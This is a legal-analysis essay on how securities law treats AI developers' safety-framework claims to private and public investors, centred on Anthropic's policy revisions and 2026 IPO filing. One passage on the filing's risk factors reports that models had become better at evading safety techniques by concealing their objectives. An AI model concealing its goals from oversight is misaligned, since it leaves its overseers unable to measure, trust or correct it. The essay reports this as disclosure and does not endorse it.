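A company can now become very large without listing its shares or filing regular reports. Until 2012, a company with substantial assets generally had to start reporting to the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record. Congress raised the limit to 2,000 that year and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025) credits that change with letting AI companies raise huge sums while staying outside the public disclosure system. A private developer does not have to discuss its risks in an annual report, and the SEC does not routinely review the documents the developer shows investors. Securities law generally does not require the developer to tell existing shareholders if it weakens its safety framework between funding rounds.

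Private investors also have no market price to help them show reliance, so each investor has to prove what they read or heard. When investors tried to bring a class action against the blood-testing company Theranos, a federal court in California refused in 2018 to presume that they had relied on its statements. The court said they had bought in "discrete offerings" through private channels and not in an efficient market. The suit rested on California law, but Winship expects the same difficulty in class actions under Rule 10b-5.

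Private buyers can't sue under Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which makes sellers liable for a misleading prospectus. Buyers who can use that section don't have to prove intent or reliance, and the seller escapes liability only by showing that it took reasonable care. The Supreme Court limited the section to public offerings in *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995). Three shareholders had sold nearly all the shares in Alloyd, a packaging manufacturer, to private buyers. When an audit showed that the company had earned less than estimated, the buyers tried to cancel the deal, arguing that the sale contract was a prospectus. The Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. A venture fund that buys shares relying on a careless misstatement about safety testing therefore can't use Section 12(a)(2), and under Rule 10b-5 it must prove at least recklessness.

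In one respect private developers are more exposed than listed ones, because the statutory safe harbor for forward-looking statements does not cover them.

### What the contract does to a fraud claim

An investor who puts hundreds of millions of dollars into a developer usually signs a purchase agreement, which can matter more than anything the company has published. Many of these agreements contain a non-reliance clause stating that the investor has not relied on any statement outside the contract. If the developer's safety framework is not part of the contract, the developer can cite the clause in court as evidence that the investor did not rely on the framework.

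The Seventh Circuit enforced such a clause in 2000 in a dispute between two brothers who owned shares in Tiger Electronics, a toy company. Arnold Rissman sold his stake to his brother Randall for $17 million. Thirteen months later, Tiger sold its assets to Hasbro for $335 million. Arnold said Randall had assured him that he would never sell the company. But Arnold had declared in the sale agreement that he was not relying on any outside promise, and the court held that this defeated his fraud claim. An investor who signed a similar clause would face the same obstacle in suing over a founder's spoken promise that "we will never drop the pause commitment."

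Not every court lets a non-reliance clause bar a claim automatically. In 2003 the Third Circuit held that such a clause could not, because the Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act. But the court did treat the clause as evidence that the buyer had not reasonably relied on statements outside the contract. The difference could decide a case, because the investor still has a chance to persuade a jury.

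Investors can protect themselves by bargaining for warranties, which are statements of fact that the company guarantees in the contract. A developer could warrant that it "has complied in all material respects with its published safety framework." If this were untrue, the investor could sue for breach of contract without proving intent to deceive. The investor could also ask for advance notice of any plan to weaken the framework, which would require the developer to explain the change to the investor. Rule 10b-5 does not impose that duty.

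Some venture contracts contain an even broader warranty, modeled on the rule, in which the company guarantees that its statements in the contract omit nothing needed to keep them from being misleading. Under this warranty, an honest mistake about safety could be a breach. Companies can limit the damages they owe for breaching a warranty, but in 2006 a Delaware court refused to let a seller do so for deliberate lies in the contract's warranties.

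The terms of private investments usually stay confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any investor has asked an AI developer for a warranty about its safety framework. An investor that negotiated dozens of warranties but none on safety would have trouble arguing later that the framework had been important to its decision to invest.

### Why large investors rarely sue

Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail and a few to make up for the rest, so a loss caused by fraud can look to them much like any other. Pollman gives several further reasons why they seldom sue. If a fund sues a founder, other founders may no longer want its money. If one of the fund's partners sits on the company's board, a lawsuit could also expose that partner's failure to notice the fraud. And by the time the truth emerges, the company may have only what remains of the investors' own money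 to pay damages with.

Not all of Theranos's backers turned against its founder, even after the company collapsed. The venture capitalist Tim Draper continued to defend her after the SEC charged her with fraud, calling Theranos one of the "extraordinary companies" that could have been a huge winner.

Investors sometimes settle possible fraud claims privately. When the board of the software startup HeadSpin discovered financial irregularities in 2020, it removed executives and arranged to return $95 million to investors. A large investor in an AI developer might similarly respond to a false safety claim by demanding a board seat or a lower share price in the next funding round. Private settlements may serve investors well, but they leave other companies with little public guidance on what counts as fraud.

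Some investors do sue. A hedge fund that had invested nearly $100 million in Theranos sued the company in Delaware in 2016 for fraud and breach of contract, and settled the following year. The investment was large enough to make hiring lawyers worthwhile, and the fund could cite meetings and documents that Theranos had prepared for it.

### Employees with shares

Employees often have more at stake than venture funds and less information about the company's finances. They can work full-time for only one company, so their salary and much of their savings may depend on it. Startups also pay them partly in shares whose value is hard to judge. Pollman describes an offer letter in which Palantir, then a private data company, showed recruits what their options would be worth if the company's value reached $50 billion, $100 billion or $200 billion.

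The headline valuation can mislead employees even when it is accurate. Venture funds usually buy preferred stock, while employees get common stock. Preferred stock comes with extra rights, such as being paid first if the company is sold cheaply. Research that Pollman cites found that employees of the payments company Square who ignored this difference would have overvalued their options by 262%.

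SEC Rule 701 lets private companies pay employees in shares without registering the shares. The company must give every recipient a copy of the share plan. If it sells more than $10 million of securities this way in a year, it must also give recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. In 2018 the finance company Credit Karma paid the SEC a $160,000 penalty for granting nearly $14 million in options without providing that information.

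A large AI developer will easily pass the $10 million threshold. Its Rule 701 document may then be one of the few places where the law requires it to describe its risks to shareholders before it goes public. Rule 701 does not mention safety frameworks. But if the document falsely told staff that outside experts tested every model, the developer would have made that claim directly to people acquiring its shares. This would help to satisfy Rule 10b-5's requirement of a connection with a purchase or sale.

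Each employee's knowledge would also matter. A safety researcher who knew that tests were missing could not plausibly claim to have been deceived, whereas an accountant might have believed what the company said. Employees rarely negotiate their share agreements, so they are unlikely to have obtained a warranty on the subject.

### Theranos, Zenefits and Nate

The SEC has punished private companies for deceiving investors, most famously in *SEC v. Holmes* (2018). Theranos raised more than $700 million by claiming that its machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but the machine could perform only a few tests, and the company processed most samples on modified commercial equipment. The SEC also alleged that Theranos had told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, when it earned little more than $100,000.

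Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Holmes paid a $500,000 penalty, returned 18.9 million shares, gave up voting control, and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company. In a separate criminal trial, a jury convicted her in January 2022 of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

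A less famous case, against Zenefits, is closer to one that might involve a safety framework. Zenefits was a private company that sold software for managing staff but earned most of its revenue as an insurance broker. It described that business favorably to investors while some of its employees sold insurance without the required licenses. In October 2017 the SEC settled with the company for $450,000 and with its former chief executive for about $510,000. Winship notes that the SEC relied only on a part of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act that does not require proof of intent. The SEC could use the same provision against a developer that sold shares after carelessly misdescribing its compliance with its own safety rules, though Zenefits had broken state law rather than a voluntary policy.

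The SEC's case against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, concerns AI more directly. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, he misled investors in both of the company's early funding rounds. According to Quinn Emanuel's account of the allegations, Saniger claimed that the app completed 93% to 97% of purchases successfully and told one investor that Nate was "an intelligent machine." The government says the true rate of automation was "effectively zero." Saniger allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed this and prioritized investors' orders so that they would go through smoothly.

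Saniger also sold some of his own shares to an investor, and Nate's backers lost tens of millions of dollars, according to Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025). The Department of Justice charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty.

As of June 2026, neither court had ruled on whether the alleged conduct was fraud. The SEC's lawsuit had moved slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain, and the criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel considers it the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial rather than settlement. A verdict would show how a jury treats exaggerated claims about AI, but a developer could still argue that breaking a promise about when it will withhold a product is different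 from lying about what the product does.

### The inquiry into OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors, and that the agency had sought internal records. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. He returned within days.

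In March 2024 OpenAI announced the findings of a review by WilmerHale, the law firm it hired after Sam Altman's dismissal. According to the company, the review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or about OpenAI's statements to investors. This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not settle whether any statement to investors was misleading. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case or published any conclusions.

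The reported inquiry shows that the SEC is willing to ask a private AI developer for its internal records, but not that the SEC would treat a change to a safety framework as a securities matter.

### Anthropic's share sales and policy revisions

Anthropic sold shares or similar securities many times while its safety framework was changing. The table lists the main versions of the framework alongside some of the company's largest fundraisings up to mid-2026.

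| Date | Safety policy | Fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | First framework, with an implied promise to pause | |
| 25 September 2023 | | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion |
| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 | |
| 22 November 2024 | | Amazon agrees to invest a further $4 billion |
| 3 March 2025 | | $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $61.5 billion |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2, with the "public commitment" | |
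| 2 September 2025 | | $13 billion, at a valuation of $183 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | | $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0, without the general promise to pause | |
| 28 May 2026 | | $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion |

The promise was in force when investors bought between 2023 and September 2025, so they would have to prove that it was already insincere then. The September 2025 round closed almost six months before the revision, and Amazon's first investment came more than two years before it. Over periods that long, a sincere change of mind is a likely explanation for the revision.

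The February 2026 round raises harder questions because Anthropic announced it only twelve days before publishing version 3.0. A long policy document takes time to write, so Anthropic had probably begun the revision before the investors committed their money. But its leaders may not yet have decided to adopt the revision, and public documents do not show when they did.

An investor would first have to prove what the company said during the sale. If executives disclosed the coming revision in a confidential briefing, the investor was not deceived. If nobody discussed the framework, the investor would have to base its claim on the version on Anthropic's website, and prove that it had read and considered that version. The best evidence would be a fundraising document that presented the promise to pause as a lasting commitment, sent by someone who knew that the company was about to drop it.

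Whether the plan was material would depend partly on how firm it was. Under the formula from *Basic*, a proposal that one policy team was still debating would matter less than a text the board had approved. The relevant moment is usually when the investor became legally bound to buy, which can be before the round is announced. When the investor committed, the developer could not have concealed a decision it had not yet made.

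A ruling in March 2026 shows how a court might treat a plan that a company did not disclose. Patrick Orlando ran Digital World, a listed shell company that raised money to merge with a business it had not yet chosen. He told investors that it had no specific target. The SEC alleges that people connected to Digital World held more than 100 conversations with Donald Trump's social media company between May and September 2021, many of them before he made that statement, according to InvestmentNews' *Court refuses to toss SEC fraud case against Digital World SPAC chief*. Bloomberg Law's *SPAC Ex-CEO Fails to Shake SEC Suit Over Trump Social Media Firm* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case because a jury could find that the plans would have influenced investors. However, choosing a merger partner was the shell company's whole purpose, while a safety policy is one of many things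 an investor in Anthropic would weigh.

The February investors would also have trouble showing a loss. The May round valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the $65 billion of new money. If Anthropic issued no other shares in between, each February share was worth about 2.4 times as much less than four months later. A private plaintiff can't recover damages without a loss. But according to the law firm Nutter, the Supreme Court held in *Sripetch v. SEC* in June 2026 that the SEC can seek a wrongdoer's profits without showing that any investor lost money.

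Buyers in the May round could not claim that Anthropic had hidden the February change, which had been public for three months. They would need to point to a different misstatement, such as a false private assurance that no further weakening was planned. An undisclosed plan to adopt version 3.4 would probably not have been material, because that version kept the main structure of version 3.0.

The lead investors' public statements would not help a claim either. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* quotes partners at two of the venture firms that led the May round. Both praised how widely businesses were using Anthropic's Claude models, and neither quoted remark mentions safety. A defense lawyer would read these remarks to the jury, although Anthropic did say that some of the money would go toward safety research.

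### Whether private companies need more policing

Scholars agree that Rule 10b-5 covers private companies but disagree about how much it should be enforced against them. Pollman argues against leaving enforcement as it is, but first sets out the case for doing so, which is that professional investors can do their own research and absorb losses. Startups also change direction often, so a court might mistake an honest failure for fraud. More lawsuits could raise insurance costs and discourage risky but valuable projects. The concern about lawsuits has some force for AI developers, which might respond to the threat of liability by telling investors less about their safety plans.

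Pollman nevertheless wants more enforcement by the SEC, because experts are no longer the only owners of private companies. Employees hold shares, and the public owns stakes through mutual and pension funds. New York City's pension funds, for instance, invested in Anthropic before its listing. She also cites a study of companies around the time they went public, which found that venture capitalists are less effective at preventing fraud when investors are optimistic about an industry. Investors have been especially optimistic about AI, so the study weakens the argument that wealthy backers will keep developers honest.

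The SEC has brought few such cases. Winship counted four in the four fiscal years to September 2019 against startups that were based in Silicon Valley or valued at more than $1 billion. By September 2020, the United States had 238 private companies worth at least $1 billion. Nobody knows how common fraud is, so these figures do not show how much went unpunished. McGuireWoods reported in April 2026 that senior SEC enforcement officials had cited a private startup's false claims about AI as an example of the misconduct they want to pursue.

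Winship doubts that enforcement can work well without better information, and she proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report fraud inside their company, but mainly at listed companies and their contractors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private employers, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only people who report to the SEC. Neither law protects a researcher at a private developer from retaliation if the researcher tells only a manager that the company has lied to investors about a safety test.

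Her proposal suits safety claims particularly well. Users of Nate's app could notice that some purchases took a long time, and a news article questioned the company's technology a year before it collapsed. Customers have no similar way to notice a skipped safety test, so the first person able to contradict the developer's account will usually be someone who works there.

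## Developers that sell shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to NPR. Rule 10b-5 still applies to the company, but a public offering brings further duties, some of which a company can breach without intending to deceive anyone.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, had already gone public, pricing a $75 billion offering in June, according to Law360's *Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk Launch SpaceX's Record $75B IPO*. OpenAI may follow. When Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft that month, CNBC reported that OpenAI was expected to file too, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a filing since, but a company can keep its draft secret until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

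### Errors without intent

In a first offering, the registration statement is usually a Form S-1, and most of it is the prospectus that buyers receive. SEC staff comment on drafts, and the sale can go ahead once the statement becomes effective. The agency does not vouch for the contents. Anthropic warns on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus."

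Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement. The company is liable even if all its executives believed what they wrote. If they wrote that outside experts test every model because a manager had wrongly told them so, their good faith would probably defeat a claim under Rule 10b-5 but not a Section 11 claim against the company.

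Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can also be liable unless they prove that they investigated with reasonable care. The banks' lawyers therefore have a reason to ask for test records before the offering. A private developer may never have its safety claims checked this way.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any made in connection with a purchase or sale | The registration statement on the day it became effective |
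| State of mind | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Irrelevant for the company |
| Missing facts | Only those that make a statement misleading | Also those the SEC's rules require |
| Reliance | Investor must prove it, sometimes with the help of a presumption | Usually not needed |
| Cause of the loss | Investor must prove it | Company must prove that something else caused it |
| Who can sue | Buyers and sellers | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering |

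Section 11 limits the damages investors can claim. Suppose a developer sells shares at $100, then admits that it never ran the tests, and the price is $70 when investors sue. Someone who bought at $100 can claim up to $30 a share. So can someone who paid $120 on the market the day after the offering, because any amount paid above the offering price doesn't count. If the company proves that a general fall in technology shares caused $20 of the drop, it owes each of them $10 a share. If the price stays above $100, investors generally can't recover anything under Section 11.

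Buyers must sue under Section 11 within a year of when they should have discovered the error, and no more than three years after the offering. If a safety failure came to light four years after the offering, buyers could not sue under Section 11, but they might still be able to sue under Rule 10b-5, which has a longer limit.

Liability under Section 11 also depends on whether the registration statement was accurate on the date it became effective. Anthropic's filing of 26 October was a preliminary version, so an error that the company corrected before the effective date would not create liability. A sincere description of its safety framework would not become false if the company weakened the framework the following spring. Section 11 would apply to a new description only if the company registered more shares for sale.

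### Facts a company has to disclose

Section 11 covers the omission of required facts, unlike the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue in Macquarie, so the SEC's disclosure requirements matter a great deal in an offering.

Two items on the list are relevant to AI safety. Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky and explain how each risk affects the company. The SEC discourages generic warnings that would fit any business. Item 303, the known-trends rule that the investors in Macquarie relied on, also applies to registration statements.

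Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year. In September its tests show that its next model will probably cross a danger threshold, in which case its own framework requires it to spend six months on safeguards before release. It had expected the model to bring in $6 billion over those months. If it sells shares in October without mentioning the likely delay, investors could argue that Item 303 required it to disclose the delay. They would not need to show that the omission made another statement misleading.

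If the board drops the rule so that the model can be released on time, the developer no longer has a delay to report. It must still consider whether releasing the model without those safeguards is a material risk under Item 105. If it is, the prospectus has to describe the risk and its possible effect on the business, but not why the board accepted it. Neither item mentions safety frameworks or requires a company to justify a change in policy.

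### Tracing shares to the offering

Section 11 protects only people who bought shares issued under the registration statement they challenge. The Supreme Court confirmed this in a 2023 case about Slack, the workplace messaging company.

Slack went public in 2019 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell on the exchange and the company issues no new shares. About 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones became available for sale at the same time. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares over several months and sued when the price fell. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he had to show that he had bought registered shares, which he could not do.

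Anthropic sold new shares in a conventional offering, which makes tracing easier at first. Earlier shareholders usually agree not to sell for some months, so almost every share on the market during that time comes from the offering. But Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, and its employees and earlier backers hold many more. Once those shares reach the market, brokers' records will seldom show whether a buyer's shares came from the offering. Courts have been strict about tracing. In 2005 the Fifth Circuit rejected a statistical argument from an investor who had bought when 99.85% of the shares in the market came from the offering at issue in that case.

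A fund that bought shares directly from the underwriters can prove where they came from, but a pension fund that acquires shares a year later through a stock index probably can't and would have to rely on Rule 10b-5.

### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic gave an unusual amount of space to risk in its filing. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) of the Associated Press counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Other reporters' counts range from 90 to 94.

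Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company acknowledged this concern even "within our organization." Anthropic warned that autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." It also told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic accident. This matters financially because shareholders would bear much of an uninsured loss.

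Some of the disclosures concern Anthropic's own safety work. Its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including research on safety, so a model with unintended goals could undermine that research. The company said its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a hostile commentary, also quotes the company's admission that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in AI development "until after it has occurred."

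The remark about models getting around safety techniques describes something that has already happened. Given the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Facebook, that wording carries less legal risk for Anthropic than a warning about what "could" happen. An investor who bought shares after reading these pages would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the general danger, and would need a more specific complaint, such as that the company knew about a serious incident and left it out.

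Anthropic also presented safety as part of its appeal. Its founders told prospective shareholders that it was "a deeply values-driven organization," and the company wrote that leading AI developers "must invest in safety and alignment." Ortutay observes that it tries to attract business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. A court would probably treat the founders' phrase as puffery and the statement about AI developers as an opinion. Both statements could still help an investor show that a more precise safety claim was material.

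The filing contains better evidence of materiality where Anthropic discusses the downsides of caution. The company warned that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. In February 2026, for example, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but Nolan reports that an appeals panel upheld the label in September and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

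Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. This warning would make it hard for Anthropic to argue later that investors had no interest in which uses of its models it allows. If it secretly dropped one of its limits on use while telling investors that the limit remained in force, the prospectus would help prove that the lie was important to them.

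### How firmly the filing binds Anthropic

Anthropic described how it decides on releases but did not promise any particular outcome. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company decides on development and deployment case by case and may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will allow outside evaluators into the company but will adopt the other measures for slowing the industry only if its rivals do too. The current framework likewise separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for everyone.

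One part of the description is more definite. According to Sharma, Anthropic states that before each model release, its Frontier Red Team analyzes capabilities that could help cyberattackers. If the company had released a model without that analysis, a plaintiff could challenge the statement under Section 11 without showing that anyone lied. Anthropic could still argue that skipping the analysis for a minor model was immaterial.

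*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the February revision, says that "Anthropic has always had the ability to revise" the framework. It concedes, however, that readers could easily get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." The concession helps investors who bought privately before February more than those who bought in November, when the new policy had been public for nine months.

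The same post says its author had been pushing for the change for about a year. That would mean someone at the company was advocating it well before the $13 billion private round of September 2025. An investor would still need to show what the company's leaders intended when they sold the shares, because one person's campaign is not a company decision. But the campaign gives a plaintiff a reason to request internal messages from that period.

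Anthropic's legal form also leaves its directors considerable freedom. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The board could use this standard to defend either delaying a profitable model or releasing it to stay competitive.

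Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. These reports could become a source of testable safety claims, because the company addresses them to investors and must support its assessment with facts.

The cover of the prospectus also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the directors who will make up a majority of the board. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), however, the trust chooses only three of the seven directors by itself. It nominates a fourth, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control to appoint or remove that director.

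A reader who saw only the cover might overestimate the trust's power, so the cover may be a half-truth. An investor who made this argument would probably lose, because the word "generally" signals an exception, the cover directs readers to a fuller account of the company's governance, and a journalist found the limit within weeks. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had left out the consent requirement altogether.

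Outside shareholders have little power to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma reports that, to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of a defined pool of votes for a year and must keep that share throughout the lawsuit. At the valuation Anthropic was seeking, such a stake would probably cost more than $100 billion. But an investor with ten shares can bring a securities claim, so securities law is one of the few ways an ordinary shareholder can challenge what Anthropic says about safety.

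### Fair warning or room to retreat

On a favorable reading, Anthropic did what disclosure law requires. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist quoted by Ortutay, said that companies entering the US market must disclose their risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. Anthropic told buyers that its technology might cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards might fail and that its founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

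Critics have objected to how Anthropic described the danger, how much freedom it kept and the reputation it traded on. Mowshowitz thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot," and also downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. Experts Ortutay interviewed about Anthropic's public-benefit pledge said the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its success.

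On 18 November, the day before trading began, a coalition of scientists, law professors and technology figures published the MisAnthropic Statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasted Anthropic's "safety" branding with what the center called a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, lists the center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

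This may be a fair accusation of hypocrisy, but it is a weak basis for a fraud claim because the center could make its first two charges from documents Anthropic had published. Mowshowitz also read in the filing that self-improving AI is the company's core plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors could read the same pages. Buyers who knew the truth can't recover under Section 11, and information that is already public adds little to the total mix.

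The lobbying charge is different, since investors can't see everything a company tells legislators. If Anthropic had told buyers that it supported a particular bill while privately working to defeat it, those buyers might have a claim. The center's charge does not establish that Anthropic did this.

A company that openly reserves the right to change its safety policy can both give investors fair warning and make later retreats easier to defend. Securities law favors such disclosure and does not penalize the company for keeping that flexibility, unless the company then describes its commitments as firmer than they are.

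Several critics asked for things that disclosure law does not provide. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery." Officials from five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic to explain how it reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with its plan to list, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). Levine had asked for a pause in the offering a month earlier. The securities laws did not require Anthropic to answer either request, and the listing went ahead on schedule.

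No investor appears to have sued Anthropic over its safety statements by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the statements were sound, because public shareholders had owned the stock for barely two weeks. Most such suits follow a sharp fall in the share price.

### Reports after the listing

A listed company must file a full report every year and a shorter one after each of the first three quarters. The annual report contains risk factors, and the company must update them in its quarterly reports if they change materially. The chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify that, to their knowledge, each report is not misleading. A developer that has described its framework as a protection against some risk will therefore have to reconsider that description for each report.

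A company must file a separate report on Form 8-K after certain events, usually within four business days. These events include a material cybersecurity incident, which could cover the theft of a model's weights, but not a change to a safety framework. A company must also disclose some amendments to the code of ethics that covers its senior officers, but it has to describe only the date and nature of the amendment.

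Gadinis, who also spoke to the Associated Press, expects listing to bring out much more information about Anthropic, partly because many more people will ask questions and the company will want their trust. The first large test came eleven days after trading began, when Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. If the pause is reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, the company will have to discuss it under Item 303 in its next report. Investors would then learn how much the company expects the delay to cost, an estimate Anthropic never had to publish when it was private.

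### SpaceX and the diversified companies

Nearly all of Anthropic's business depends on its AI models. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet service, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, software and cloud computing. These four companies also publish safety frameworks or own companies that do, but their other businesses would make it harder for an investor to show that a false statement in a framework was material.

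If a safety failure reduced the value of an AI business by 20%, a company with no other business would lose 20% of its value. A larger company that gets 5% of its value from AI models would lose 1%, which is within the range of an ordinary day's trading. Its lawyers would argue that few shareholders buy its stock because of a policy on biological weapons.

Their argument has limits, as a case about Alphabet's social network, Google+, shows. In 2018 Google found that a software flaw had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of Google+ users to outside developers. Alphabet did not disclose the flaw, and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not changed materially. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over those reports. Google+ was small and earned Alphabet little, but people's willingness to trust Google with their data affected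 the whole company. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

An AI accident could spread in the same way, especially if a company has built one model into its search engine, office software and cloud services. Liability for a catastrophe could also exceed the value of the business that caused it. A developer with many products is therefore much better protected against claims over small breaches of its framework than against claims that it concealed a serious danger.

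General declarations give investors even less basis for a fraud claim. Ortutay recalls that Google placed its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

### Sending investors to arbitration

Some investors in listed companies may have to arbitrate their claims instead of suing in court. On 17 September 2025 the SEC announced that a company's decision to require arbitration would no longer affect whether the agency speeds up approval of the company's registration statement. The SEC's staff had discouraged arbitration clauses for years, and the investment firm Carlyle dropped one from its planned offering in 2012 after meeting resistance.

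According to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, SpaceX has adopted terms that prohibit class actions and steer shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury. Lawyers told Law360 that investors would certainly challenge this untested arrangement in court.

If the terms survive, they will weaken the legal pressure on SpaceX to be accurate about xAI's safety practices. An investor who lost $3,000 because of a false safety claim would not spend several hundred thousand dollars on lawyers and economists to recover it. A class action spreads those costs over everyone who lost money. Arbitration is also usually confidential, so other shareholders might never see the internal records disclosed in a case, and the decision would not guide later courts. Large funds could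 still afford to bring individual claims, and the terms do not bind the SEC or federal prosecutors.

The company may not save as much as it hopes. The lawyers warned that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate proceedings, and a company usually has to pay fees in each one. If thousands of small shareholders brought the same complaint separately, it could cost the company much more than a single class action.

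Anthropic would have trouble copying SpaceX's compulsory arbitration of securities claims because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, while SpaceX is incorporated in Texas. Delaware amended its corporate law in 2025 so that a company restricting where shareholders may sue must leave them at least one court in the state, and lawyers generally read this as ruling out compulsory arbitration of these claims. A developer worried about lawsuits over its safety statements can therefore reduce the risk by choosing where to incorporate, without changing its statements or safety practices.

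## How regulators and courts treated softened sustainability pledges

Large companies published pledges about pollution, working conditions and climate change long before AI developers published safety frameworks, and many of those companies have since missed or dropped their pledges. Regulators, shareholders and campaigners have sued over some of these pledges, and the cases are probably the best available evidence of how the law would treat a weakened safety framework.

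Critics call much of this conduct ESG-washing, which means overstating environmental, social or governance (ESG) practices to investors or customers. The label lumps together three different situations: claiming a practice that does not exist, announcing a goal with no plan behind it, and openly replacing a goal with an easier one. An AI developer that reports tests it never ran is claiming a practice that does not exist. A developer that promises much stronger security by 2028 without checking whether it can build it has a goal without a plan. Anthropic openly lowered a goal when it dropped its general promise to pause.

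### False claims about current practice

In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed in Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The dam's owner, the iron ore producer Vale, had shares and bonds trading in the United States. The SEC (2022) sued Vale three years later, alleging that since 2016 the company had manipulated several safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates of the dam's stability. Meanwhile, Vale told investors in its sustainability reports that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that all its dams had certificates of stability. It raised more than $1 billion in US debt markets during the alleged deception.

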